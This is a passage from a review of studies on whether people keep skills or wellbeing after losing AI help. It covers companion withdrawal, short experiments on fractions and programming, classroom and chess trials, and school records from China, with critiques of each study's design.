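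Psychiatrists have long tested whether the benefits of treatment last after it ends. *Enduring effects of psychotherapy, antidepressants and their combination for depression* (Voderholzer, Barton and colleagues, 2024) gathered 19 randomized trials that followed patients for at least a year after treatment ended. In the pooled trials that compared psychotherapy alone with antidepressants alone, the risk of relapse or recurrence after psychotherapy was 0.58 times the risk after antidepressants. Patients could seek other treatment during the follow-up, so they were not always without help. Even so, the trials show that researchers can study what remains after emotional support ends.

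One suggested reason for the advantage is that patients in therapy learn skills they can go on using, an explanation that *Preventing relapse with personalized smart‐messaging after cognitive behavioural therapy* reports for cognitive behavioural therapy. A test of AI companions should therefore measure coping as well as mood. Researchers could ask what people did on their last bad evening, and whether they managed to calm down, deal with the problem or ring someone. They should measure loneliness with an established questionnaire, and contact with people by counting conversations and hours. They need both measures because someone may feel content while seeing nobody, or see more people and feel just as lonely.

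*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Most of them used ChatGPT mainly for productivity. The one-day group had also agreed to stop, which makes it a better comparison than people who were never asked. A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses and checked ChatGPT histories for messages sent from any device. Participants reported their social contact almost daily, completed loneliness questionnaires, and answered another survey two weeks after the break.

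Dropout was still uneven, with 85.9% of the two-week group completing the main study's final survey, compared with 74.3% of the one-day group, perhaps because the longer break paid a bonus of $80 and the shorter one $5.71. A determined participant could also have used a different assistant on their phone undetected, unless they admitted it.

Asking existing users to stop shows the effect of a break, but not whether months of use had left them better or worse off than if they had never started. That would require a group that never started, and both groups here had the same sort of history with AI. The comparison is therefore closer to a TRC stretched over two weeks than to an ETE. By the follow-up survey, people were also free to use AI again, so the survey measured the lasting effect of a break, not life without AI.

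### Early distress and the state weeks later

The date of measurement matters even more for companions than for skills. Someone who has just lost a companion may be miserable for a week because she misses it, but this distress is weak evidence of how she will be in two months. In *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), one user who had tried to leave her AI companion said she could not stay away for even a few days. A study that measures her on the third day will record distress, but by two months she may have gone back to the companion, and leaving her out would make the break look easier than it was. Researchers need to follow everyone, including those who return, and record when they returned and whether they had wanted to.

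Doctors face a similar difficulty when patients stop taking antidepressants. Withdrawal symptoms can look like returning depression, and *Deprescription of Psychotropics in Children and Adolescents* warns that confusing the two may lead to restarting a drug too soon. Its rule of thumb is that withdrawal usually appears within hours or days and relapse over weeks or months. The *Canadian Network for Mood and Anxiety Treatments (CANMAT) 2023 Update* likewise says withdrawal symptoms generally start within a few days and pass within a few weeks, although some patients have them for months. *Dependence, withdrawal and rebound of CNS drugs* describes a third possibility, rebound, in which the original symptoms return worse than before treatment.

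Timing alone does not clearly separate withdrawal from relapse. Volkmann, Abulikemu and colleagues (2025), in *Do withdrawal symptoms predict depression relapse after antidepressant cessation?*, followed 103 patients who were coming off antidepressants. Withdrawal symptoms peaked around day 22 and depressive symptoms around day 28. Patients with more withdrawal symptoms tended to have more depressive symptoms and were more likely to relapse. Early distress after losing an AI companion may therefore help predict a person's later state, so researchers should record it separately instead of discarding it.

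Losing a chatbot is only partly comparable to stopping a drug. Dizziness can help a doctor recognize antidepressant withdrawal, but a person who loses a chatbot has no such telltale symptom. A craving may not appear either. *Restricting social networking site use for one week produces varied effects* found mixed effects on mood and no increase in the desire to use the sites.

Researchers can measure often at first and then keep measuring. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses a statistical model that estimates the jump in distress on the day a companion changes or disappears separately from the daily trend afterwards. Two shutdowns could cause the same jump, but users of one companion might recover within a fortnight while users of the other are still struggling months later. An average over the whole period would obscure that difference.

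No study should take a companion away from someone in crisis. Trattner likewise argues against withholding AI during real, high-stakes decisions. Researchers can instead work with volunteers who want to stop, or give people a companion for a fixed period that everyone knows will end. In both cases, they can have human help ready for the first days without the companion.

A fixed period also lets researchers measure people before they start. Suppose a man scores 60 on a loneliness scale before he has a companion and 45 while he uses it. If he is back at 60 two months after the period ends, the companion helped only while he used it. If he scores 50, he has kept some of the benefit, and if he scores 70, he is lonelier than when he began. Researchers who first measured him while he was using the companion would see his loneliness rise from 45 in all three cases, and could mistake a return to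 his original score for harm.

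## Short experiments in which the AI is removed

In most experiments that take an AI away and test people without it, participants have had the AI for less than an hour. Researchers can easily assign people at random for that long and keep nearly all of them to the end. But nobody becomes dependent on an assistant in fifteen minutes, so these studies mainly show whether brief help leaves people better or worse prepared for the next problem. The experiments below all concern thinking skills, not companionship.

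### Fractions and reading passages

Liu and colleagues ran the largest of these studies, three experiments that recruited 1,222 people online and analysed data from 1,058. In the first experiment, everyone did 15 fraction problems. The AI group had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12. The researchers had given it each problem and its solution in advance, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The assistant then disappeared without warning, and both groups did the last three problems alone. Participants could skip problems, and their pay did not depend on their score.

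The table gives the results for the unassisted problems at the end of each experiment.

| | Solved, AI group | Solved, control group | Skipped, AI group | Skipped, control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment (fractions) | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Second experiment (fractions) | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Third experiment (reading) | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The 17-point gap in the first experiment is probably too large. Liu and colleagues wanted to leave out people who could not do basic fractions, so they excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. But people in the AI group who could not do fractions could pass that test by copying answers. Together with an attention check, the rule removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group (26%) and only 6 of the 191 in the AI group (3%). The AI group therefore kept weak participants like those removed from the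 control group, and would probably have scored lower at the end even if the AI had no effect.

In the second experiment, the pretest described earlier screened people before anyone had the AI, and the two groups lost similar shares of participants. The control group also had a sidebar with worked solutions to the pretest problems, which was removed at the same time as the AI. The gap in solved problems shrank to 6 percentage points, meaning the AI group solved about one problem fewer for every five or six people. The difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. Among people who had solved all three pretest problems, the AI group solved 78% of the problems at the end and the control group solved 85%, so the smaller gap does not seem to come from weak participants.

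The third experiment used reading questions like those on the SAT, an American college admissions test. Here the gap was 13 points, and the AI group skipped clearly more questions. The researchers also counted answers given in under five seconds as skips, since nobody could have read the texts that fast. The best evidence that people give up sooner after losing an AI therefore comes from the smallest of the three experiments, which had 168 people.

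After the second experiment, Liu and colleagues asked people in the AI group how they had used the assistant. The 61% who had mostly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems. The 27% who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same share as the control group. These groups had done about equally well on the pretest, but that doesn't establish that getting answers caused the lower score or that hints are harmless.

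The other 12%, who said they had not used the AI, make that conclusion doubtful. They solved 89%, which was 12 points more than the control group, though both groups had practised without AI. The AI can hardly explain that difference, so it probably reflects the sort of person who ignores an available assistant. A similar difference between people could account for the whole 11-point gap between those who asked for hints and those who asked for answers.

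People who had asked for answers also scored 11 points lower at the end than on their own pretest. They may have improved less than the control group rather than lost skill, because the final problems were harder. The pretest had only one-step problems, while two of the three final problems took several steps. The control group's score stayed about level despite this, which suggests that its members had improved.

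By the final test, the control group had worked through 11 or 12 fraction problems unaided and had seen the correct solution after each wrong answer. Many people in the AI group had done little practice of this kind. The experiments therefore found a negative epistemic transfer effect (ETE) when they compared AI use with practice without AI, but they did not compare AI use with no practice. One of the three final fraction problems was also identical to a practice problem, so scores may partly reflect memory of that problem.

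Liu and colleagues tested participants immediately after removing the AI, and they acknowledge that they do not know whether the gap would last for hours or days. They worry that the effect could build up over months of daily use. It might equally fade, and a 15-minute experiment cannot show which would happen.

### Learning a programming library

The fraction experiments tested a skill that most adults had encountered at school, whereas Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied programmers learning something new. Their 52 participants, mostly professional or freelance developers, knew the programming language Python but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with it. All participants had instructions and web search, and half also had a chat assistant that could see their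 code and write the full solution on request.

Everyone then took a quiz without AI, in which they had to explain concepts, read code and find bugs. The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, a gap of about 15% of the marks (given as 17% in the paper).

The AI group finished only slightly sooner on average, and the difference was not statistically significant, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes composing questions for the assistant. But four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time on the second program, while everyone with AI finished. Without the time limit, the average time saved would probably have been larger.

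The gap in quiz scores was widest on the questions about finding bugs. In the screen recordings, Shen and Tamkin saw that the typical person without AI ran into three errors and the typical person with AI ran into only one. Fixing some of those errors required understanding how Trio works. If people learn to find errors by fixing them, an assistant that prevents errors also removes the practice. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, so this explanation is better treated as a good guess than as a tested one.

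They also sorted the AI users by how they had used the assistant.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Asked a question or two, then had it write the code | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Had it repeatedly check or fix their code | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
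| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |

The groups are tiny, and people chose how to use the assistant, as they did in Liu and colleagues' experiments. Those who kept asking it to fix their code were the slowest and scored lowest, perhaps because people who are struggling ask for more fixes. The two people in the last row started by getting the complete answer, and differed from those in the first row mainly in asking about it afterwards. Typing out the AI's code by hand instead of pasting it made no notable difference to quiz scores, so simply spending longer on an answer may not help.

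Shen and Tamkin had trouble keeping their no-AI group from using AI. In their first pilot study, 35% of the group used it, and in the second about 25% did, despite stricter warnings. They then moved to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings. The pilot rates are far higher than the 1% of submissions in which Sehgal and colleagues found AI use on Prolific, so people may be more tempted to use AI for programming tasks than in most online studies.

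The quiz came right after the task and did not ask anyone to write code, so it doesn't show whether the AI users could have written a Trio program the next day. They also had little reason to learn the library, since the researchers paid a flat fee and told everyone to work as fast as they could. A developer who expects to use Trio for the next two years might ask the same assistant different questions.

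In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), students took a quiz immediately after a programming session and again 48 hours later. The 26 students who had worked without AI did better both times than the 29 who had used it. One question asked them to recall a line of their own code. Immediately after the session, 85% of the students without AI recalled one accurately, compared with 48% of the AI group. Two days later the figures were 65% and 45%, so the gap had narrowed from 37 points to 20.

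Recalling a line of code is an odd measure of learning, because some students in the AI group were presumably trying to remember code they had not written. The students without AI also worked nearly twice as long on one of the tasks, 11.4 minutes against 5.9. The AI group might have done better if they had spent the time they saved on another exercise. Extra time is a weaker explanation for Shen and Tamkin's result, because their two groups spent similar amounts of time on the task.

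An older study of beginners found no such loss. In *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (2023), some learners trained with Codex, an OpenAI model that writes code, and others trained without it. On a test the next day, the Codex group scored 61.3% on writing programs and the others scored 62.9%. On modifying programs, the scores were 59.7% and 59.3%. The Codex group did better on multiple-choice questions about arrays, scoring 32% against the others' 13%, though both scores were low.

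Scores varied so much between learners that it is hard to rule out a true difference of about 15 points in either direction on writing programs. The researchers also left out topics on which a learner had got less than halfway in training. If Codex helped some weak learners past that point, the analysis kept their results on those topics but dropped those of similar learners without Codex, as in Liu and colleagues' first experiment. That would make Codex look worse than it was, so the study gives no reason to think that beginners lost anything by using it.

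### Essays and brain recordings

The best-known experiment of this kind also asked people to recall their own work. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025) had 54 people write essays in three sessions. Eighteen used a language model, 18 a search engine and 18 neither. Electrodes on their scalps recorded the brain's electrical activity. The language model group had trouble quoting from their own essays. Their recordings also showed the weakest connectivity, meaning that signals from different parts of the scalp were the least closely related.

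These results describe people who still had the tool. Only 18 people returned for the fourth session, which tested withdrawal. Those who had used the language model now wrote alone, and those who had written alone now used the model. The former model users showed reduced connectivity in two frequency bands, which Kosmyna and colleagues interpreted as a sign of under-engagement. The paper's title calls the accumulated effect "cognitive debt".

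The fourth session lacked its most important comparison, a group that had written alone in every session. Without one, we can't tell what the former model users' recordings would have looked like if they had never used the AI. Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in their *Comment on* the study, add that people were writing on prompts they had seen before. Someone who returns to a familiar topic may need less effort whatever tool they used the first time. A group that kept the same tool for a familiar prompt would have shown how much of the change came from familiarity.

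Stanković and colleagues calculate that a study with this design would need about 159 participants to detect a medium-sized effect reliably. They also found that the paper contradicts itself about the fourth session. It reports in one place that the former model users quoted their essays more accurately than the people who had switched to the model, and in another the reverse. The brain recordings are also hard to interpret, because lower connectivity can reflect a change of strategy, attention or motivation. Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?* reported that scientists had warned against reading too much into the experiment.

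The difficulty with quoting is the more believable finding, but it may arise simply because people remember their own sentences better than those a model wrote for them. The search engine users quoted their essays about as well as people with no tool, and Stanković and colleagues think this fits poorly with the idea that any delegation builds up a debt. A person who can't quote a model's sentences may also still write as well as before.

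### Logic puzzles with a price on help

In the logic-puzzle study mentioned earlier, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, a team at the University of California, Irvine, tested 124 people. Each puzzle gave five clues to the order of six objects, and solving it earned one point. For 20 minutes between the two unassisted tests, people in two of the three groups could request help from a simulated AI. Each request revealed the correct position of one object and deducted 0.1 or 0.18 points.

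The researchers varied the price of help to influence how much people used, without telling anyone to use it. People offered cheaper help asked for it about twice as often, an average of 6.67 times compared with 3.33, though the difference was statistically weak. Every group improved, but the group with cheaper help improved least.

In the final phase, all three groups placed about the same number of objects correctly, but the cheap-help group was slower. It took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for people who had never had help and 87 for those who had had expensive help. Having an AI available evidently did not slow everyone down, since the expensive-help group was at least as quick as the group without help.

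The team also checked whether people's results in the middle phase predicted how they would do alone. The prediction was too high by 0.22 correct objects a minute for those who had bought help, and too low by 0.15 for everyone else. Suppose two people both place four objects a minute in the middle phase, but one works out all four while the other works out three and buys the fourth. Their predicted scores would be the same, so once the help stops, the prediction would be too low for the first person and too high for the second.

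To estimate what people had learned, the team built a model that relied on scores only from the two phases without help. It treats ability as something hidden that makes a person both more accurate and faster, and it estimates each person's ability before and after the middle phase:

ability after = ability before + change

expected change = 0.67 − 0.53 × ability before + 0.13 × solo share

Solo share is the fraction of time on each puzzle that a person spends working before first asking for help. In the model, someone with average starting ability and average solo share is expected to gain 0.67, or about two-thirds of the typical spread in starting ability. People tended to gain more if they started out weaker or spent a larger share of their time working alone before asking.

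When the team used the number of requests instead of solo share, it found almost no relationship with improvement. If two people each ask for help ten times, one as soon as a puzzle appears and the other after trying for a minute, the model with solo share predicts more improvement for the second person, while the model that counts requests predicts the same improvement for both.

The evidence for solo share is thin, however, because its 95% interval (0.002 to 0.246) only just excludes zero. That interval also overlaps with the one for the number of requests (−0.122 to 0.124), so the study doesn't establish that either matters more. The researchers also did not control how long anyone worked alone, and patient people may both wait longer before asking and learn more from each puzzle.

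Wu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI Usage and Informativeness on Skill Development*, gave 132 people similar puzzles but varied how much of the answer the help revealed. In one group, a request for help revealed one of the six positions, which leaves 120 possible orders before anyone looks at the clues. In another group, it revealed three, which leaves six. If seeing more of the answer is what stops people learning, the second group should have learned less.

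It did not, at least on average. People who could reveal three positions did better than the no-AI group while they had the help and about as well after losing it. People who could reveal only one did no better than the no-AI group while they had the help and somewhat worse afterward, although this later difference was not statistically significant at the usual level. Wu and colleagues also cite earlier work in which AI assistance improved immediate performance without later loss of skill.

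The average may hide opposite effects on different people. Among people who started in the stronger half, those with the more revealing help ended up placing 5.19 objects correctly a minute, compared with 4.82 for those without AI. In the weaker half, the figures were 2.63 with the help and 3.36 without AI. The stronger people tended to ask for help later and more selectively. Each subgroup had only about 20 people, so the pattern needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

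Wu and colleagues then matched AI users with non-users who had started at a similar level. Heavy users, who had asked for help on more than 40% of the puzzles, later placed 4.15 of the six objects correctly on average, compared with 4.99 for their matches, and took about 37 seconds longer per puzzle. Light users did at least as well as their matches. Matching on starting scores makes the comparison fairer, but two people with the same score can still differ in how much they want to learn.

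### What separates harm from gain

The clearest losses came with the fraction problems and the Trio programs, where the AI could do the entire task and took over practice that the control group still got. This fits offloading theory, but none of these experiments tested whether people keep a skill when the AI takes over only other parts of the task.

In several of the studies, people who kept thinking while they used the AI did better later, whether they asked for hints, asked about concepts or tried the puzzle first. But people chose how to use the AI in each of these studies, so motivation or confidence could explain the pattern in all of them. More studies of the same kind would not remove this problem.

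The better evidence comes from studies in which researchers decided what kind of help people got. In the experiment on recommending exercise that Trattner cites, people did better alone after explanations that contrasted one choice with another. In a trial in Turkish schools, a tutor designed to scaffold learning did less harm than an ordinary assistant. Both results suggest that the design of the help matters, not just the character of the person using it. But in Wu and colleagues' study, which also controlled the kind of help, help that revealed more of the answer did no worse. How much of the answer an AI reveals is therefore, on its own, a poor guide to how people will do without it.

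The timing of requests for help may matter more. Researchers could test this by giving everyone the same puzzles and the same assistant, but making half of the participants wait a minute before the help button works. If working alone first builds the skill, the people who had to wait should do better without the AI a week later. If they did no better, the link between how much people work alone and how much they improve would probably come from the kind of people who choose to wait.

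## Trials lasting weeks in schools, courses and training

The short experiments do not show whether the losses would grow or disappear if people had an AI for weeks. Trials in schools, courses and clubs come closer to answering this, but a long trial does not necessarily test whether effects last after students lose access to the AI. One trial ran for a whole semester but always tested students within minutes of their losing access. Another gave students an AI for only 35 minutes but tested them again a week later.

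### Mathematics classes in Turkey

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2025, *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*) ran the semester-long trial at a large high school in Turkey in the autumn of 2023. Nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes took part in four 90-minute sessions. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, students practised problems, and then they sat an exam without books, laptops or AI. Each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem, and both the practice and the exam counted towards students' grades.

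The researchers assigned whole classes to one of three kinds of practice. Control classes had their textbooks and notes. A second set of classes also had a chat with GPT-4, which was instructed only to help the student with the problem. The third set had the same chat with much longer instructions, which told the model to ask what the student had tried, give as little help as possible at first, and never reveal the full solution. Teachers also added the correct solution and a list of common mistakes to these instructions.

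The table is calculated from results in the 2024 working paper *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*. Those results are adjusted for students' earlier grades and for differences between teachers, graders and sessions.

| | Practice score | Exam score, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Control group | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| Plain chat | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| Hint tutor | 64.5% | 31.7% |

In relative terms, practice scores rose by 48% with the plain chat and 127% with the hint tutor. On the exam, the plain-chat group scored 17% below the control group. In a simpler comparison that the researchers had planned in advance, the loss was 3.5 points, or about 11%, so the size of the harm is less certain than its existence.

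The hint tutor prevented that harm. Students who used it scored 36 points higher than students with a textbook during practice, but did no better on the exam minutes later. The estimate is precise enough to make a true exam gain of more than about two points unlikely. This result is close to what Trattner calls "on loan", because the comparison students had also been practising.

Some of the practice gain probably came from the tutor's help rather than the students' own work. The tutor could give the next step to a student who stayed stuck, and it told students whether an answer was right, so they could keep trying until one was right.

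The plain chat's mistakes do not seem to explain the harm it did. When the researchers asked it for the answers, it got only 51% right, but the group's exam deficit was not clearly larger on problems where GPT-4 tended to reason wrongly about the matching practice problem. Most students in the group seem to have copied without following the reasoning, right or wrong. In every session, their two most common opening messages repeated the question or asked for the answer. In the hint-tutor classes, the most common opening message by the fourth session was the student's own attempt. Current models would make far fewer mistakes on school mathematics, so a plain chat would presumably raise practice scores more today. But more reliable answers would not give students any more reason to work through them.

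The plain-chat group did not notice that it had done worse than the control group. When Bastani and colleagues asked students after each exam how much they had learned and how well they had done, the plain-chat group rated both about as highly as the control group did. The hint-tutor group rated its exam performance higher than the control group rated its own, although it had not done better. Both AI groups were also willing to give up more exam time for AI help than the control group was, by about two minutes for the plain-chat group and nearly four for the hint-tutor group.

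Every exam came right after practice, so the trial did not measure what students knew a week later. In the memory experiments described earlier, easy practice tended to look best on immediate tests, so the plain chat might have lowered scores more on a later test. If the hint tutor made students think harder than a textbook does, its benefit might also have appeared only later.

### Chess players with a help button

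Two of the same researchers next worked with Stefanos Poulidis of the business school INSEAD on *Self-Regulated AI Use Hinders Long-Term Learning* (2025), a study of learners who could decide how much help to take. Poulidis describes the experiment in INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning*. More than 200 chess club members trained for 12 weeks in an app where they played a chess engine set to their level.

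According to the project's page, *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, the app alerted every player in the trial when a position contained an especially good move, without revealing it. After they moved, the app confirmed that they had found it or showed them what they had missed. Half of the players also had a button that revealed the best move whenever they wanted.

After 12 weeks, both groups had improved when tested without AI, players without the button by 64% and players with it by 30%. The gap remained in tests some weeks after the training ended, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning?*. This makes the trial better evidence of a lasting difference than the Turkish exams.

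The trial had no randomly assigned group that trained without AI. Glessmer (2026), in *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)*, notes that both groups improved more than club members who had not taken part. But those members had not been assigned to stay out, and they also missed the extra practice in the app. The button did harm compared with alerts alone, but players who had it may still have been better off than if they had never joined the trial.

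Players with the button also completed 24% fewer training games. If improvement were proportional to the number of games, that would have cut a 64% gain to about 49%, so less practice probably explains some of the gap but not all. Poulidis traces the loss to requests for help with positions that were difficult but within the player's reach. Asking about very easy or very hard positions made little difference. Because players chose when to ask, this finding is less certain than the overall comparison between groups.

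In the first week, players with the button pressed it about five times a game. By week 12 they pressed it 11 times a game, or once every three to four moves. They knew this was bad for their chess. One told the researchers, "Using the option won't win me games against humans later on." When asked what they would choose for future training, 40% of these players picked a version with no tips, the most popular answer in their group. The button did less harm to more motivated players, but stronger players were no better protected than beginners.

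Rising use that people regret looks more like dependence than anything in the short experiments. But the app also ranked players on a leaderboard, partly by performance, so some may have pressed the button to improve their rank. That would be a sensible response to a badly chosen reward rather than a failure of self-control.

Chess players have trained with computers for decades. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) cites earlier research in which training with chess computers raised players' ratings by roughly 11 points a year. The computer played the opponent, and the player still had to find every move.

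### Four weeks of checking headlines

The four-week study of misinformation mentioned earlier is weaker evidence, although its main result sounds worse. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025), 67 people judged whether news headlines with pictures were real or fake, in sessions at the start, after two weeks and after four. In each session, they first judged four items alone, then discussed the same items with GPT-4o, which argued for the correct answer, and judged them again. Finally, they judged new items without GPT-4o.

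The conversations raised accuracy by 21 percentage points on average. On the new items that followed, accuracy was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first, almost entirely because people took more fake items for real. Accuracy at the beginning of each session fell by only the 6.8 points reported earlier, which could be due to chance. Rani and colleagues think the larger drop may partly reflect tiredness or a short-lived effect of having just had help. Either would be a problem for someone who keeps reading the news after closing the chatbot, but wouldn't mean they had lost a skill.

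The study had no group working without AI, so it cannot show that the AI caused the 15.3-point fall either. If people who judged the same headlines without AI had also become about 15 points less accurate, the AI would not have reduced accuracy. If they had improved by 10 points through practice, the AI would have reduced accuracy by about 25 points.

These participants always committed to a judgement before the AI replied, which should help according to most theories of learning, but it evidently did not make them better at judging new headlines. The AI talked people out of 81% of their initial mistakes, but persuading someone that one picture is fake may teach them little about how to check the next. Guiding questions from the AI were associated with better unaided detection of fakes at the start of sessions, and immediate answers with worse detection. The direction of causation is unclear,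 since people who were already good at the task may have had different conversations.

### A surprise test after 45 days

In *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch*, Barcaui (2025) randomly assigned 120 business students at a Brazilian university to prepare a ten-minute talk on a topic in artificial intelligence, with or without ChatGPT. They had two weeks to prepare. About 45 days later, he invited them to a session without telling them its purpose and gave them 20 multiple-choice questions. The ChatGPT group got 57.5% right and the other group got 68.5%.

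Only 85 of the 120 students took the test. The two groups lost almost equal numbers, but the missing students could still have biased the result. Barcaui did not check whether the students without ChatGPT avoided it, and more than 60% of them were frequent users. Secret use would probably have narrowed the gap between the groups, so it is not a reason to think the true effect was smaller.

The content of the test is a bigger worry. Each student prepared one topic, but the test covered all of them. Many of the questions were therefore probably about topics that students had only heard classmates present, and it's hard to see how using ChatGPT for their own talks would affect their answers to those.

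Barcaui concludes that the ChatGPT group forgot faster, but he did not test anyone at the end of the two weeks. His forgetting curves are based on the assumption that both groups started at 100%. The ChatGPT group could equally have learned less to begin with and forgotten at the same rate.

The AI group reported studying less, an average of 3.2 hours compared with 5.8. Adjusting for study time reduced the gap from 11 points to 6.5. However, the adjustment relies on students' own estimates of their hours, and the published figures for those hours are inconsistent. The averages and spreads imply a test statistic of about 10.8, but the article reports 4.92. It is therefore uncertain how much of the loss came from learning less in each hour and how much came from studying for fewer hours, which a teacher could fix by setting more work.

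### Trials in which AI left a gain

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in the United States up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on it. Half could use AI, and about 70% of them did. The other half had the same introductory reading and could search the web. Both groups spent about the same time learning.

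On a test taken without AI straight afterwards, the group that had been allowed to use AI scored 7.2 points higher than the other group, which scored 56.3%. A week later, 205 of the students returned and took a longer, unannounced test. The AI group was still 3.9 points ahead of the other group, which scored 50.0%. When both groups wrote new essays without AI, the AI group's were better by 0.24 standard deviations.

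The later test result is less certain than the earlier one, since a gap that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time if AI made no difference. But it is less likely to have been distorted by cheating. More students in the AI group broke the rules during the first test, and leaving out those who admitted it cut the gain almost in half. Neither the proctors nor the students reported any cheating during the second test.

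Middlebury students used ordinary ChatGPT with no instructions to hold back answers, much like the plain chat that did harm in Turkey, so a better-designed tutor cannot explain their better result. What students asked for may explain some of it. At Middlebury, 56% of those allowed to use AI asked it to explain concepts and 29% asked it to draft text, whereas the Turkish students mostly wanted the answer. The task also mattered. Copying the solution to an equation skips the work the exam will test, but getting help from ChatGPT with writing can leave more time to read about gene editing. The Middlebury students with AI did shift some of their time from writing to reading and searching. They also knew that a test was coming and that correct answers would earn them tickets in a cash lottery.

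Contractor and Reyes found that gains lasted for students who used AI as a tutor and faded for those who had it write for them. Only six or seven people (9% of the AI users) were in the second group, and they had chosen to use AI that way. The result agrees with the patterns in the short experiments and has the same weakness.

The 14 other studies they compared with their own also found a positive effect on average, with AI raising test scores by 0.19 standard deviations (95% interval 0.08 to 0.29). But how much people learn varies widely. They cite work by Autor and colleagues (2026) in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unassisted work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones, who had more left to learn.

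Several of the AI tutors that have done well guide the student more than an ordinary chatbot does. *StudentBench* (2026) compared AI tutors with human tutors for the GRE, an American admissions test for graduate school, and found equivalent gains. The AI tutors planned a lesson around the questions a student had got wrong on a first test and wrote new problems for it. In a trial with 165 pupils in British secondary schools, *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), Google's LearnLM tutor did at least as well as human tutors. A human tutor reviewed every LearnLM message before the pupil saw it, so a school that used LearnLM unsupervised could not count on the same result.

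*Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026), a review of such trials, lists a university physics course studied by Kestin and colleagues (2025) among those in which structured AI tutoring improved learning. According to the review, the evidence for lasting gains on new problems is far thinner than for short-term gains. It also reports that long-term access to Khanmigo, a tutor that schools already use, did not automatically lead students to have real tutoring conversations with it.

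*Beyond Access* (Amanlou, Amou-Jafari and colleagues, 2026) tested whether students can be taught to use an AI tutor well, in a four-week statistics course at the University of Tehran. One group practised without AI, one used a chatbot freely, and one used the same chatbot after training in how to ask for explanations and single steps instead of answers. Everyone took weekly quizzes without help, and a final exam two weeks after the last quiz.

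Trained students followed somewhat more of the six rules for good use, an average of 3.2 compared with 2.4 among untrained students. Their quiz scores looked promising only after the researchers regrouped four students by how they had actually used the chatbot. An untrained student who asks for one step at a time may well be a better student, so the regrouped scores cannot show that the training worked. With 37 students left in the analysis, 12 or 13 to a group, the trial could have detected only a very large effect.

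## Evidence from exam records, clinics and service outages

Few trials last longer than a semester, and in most of them researchers choose the AI, the task and the day the help ends. Schools, clinics and companies keep records on many more people for much longer. Researchers can sometimes use those records to study what happens when AI is introduced or breaks down. But nobody assigned the AI at random, so researchers have to estimate what would have happened without it. Every method of doing that depends on an assumption that the data can support but cannot prove.

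### Students who started using AI at different times

Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, followed 26,811 students in grades 7 to 12 in one county in central China, with records covering 30 months. Almost none used generative AI in September 2022. By June 2025 about 80% did, mostly through Chinese chatbots such as Doubao and DeepSeek that they had chosen themselves. The local education bureau supplied their homework scores and the results of monthly closed-book exams. The homework platform also recorded when each student opened and submitted an assignment.

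The students took up AI in different months, a pattern known as staggered adoption. This let the researchers compare each month's starters with students who never started. For students who began in January, for example, the estimated effect by June is:

effect = starters' change from December to June − never-users' change from December to June

Comparing changes in scores instead of the scores themselves removes any lasting difference between the two groups. Subtracting the never-users' change removes anything that affected everyone, such as a hard June exam. The remainder is the effect of AI only if the starters' scores would have changed as much as the never-users' scores without it, which economists call the parallel-trends assumption. In the ten months before the starters took up AI, the two groups' scores moved together and were almost identical.

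Six to ten months after students started using AI, their homework scores were 18% higher and their time per assignment had fallen from 64 minutes to about 45, but their exam scores were 20% lower. The monthly exams mostly cover recent lessons, so much of this drop probably reflects material the students never learned rather than skills they lost.

Similar trends beforehand cannot rule out another change that happens just as a student takes up AI. The World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital* gives the example of a child whose parents leave to work in another part of China, and who might both turn to AI for help and fall behind because the parents are gone. Strömberg and colleagues reply that only five students who were not using AI had a drop of more than 20% over six months. That count is weaker evidence than it seems, because it leaves out struggling students once they take up AI.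 But large drops were also rare in 2022 and 2023, when most students had not yet taken up AI. Family trouble is also unlikely to have led 80% of a county's students to use chatbots.

The students reported their own start dates, which their teachers had told them to look up in their registration records. If the reported dates were too late, scores should have begun to fall before them, but the scores did not.

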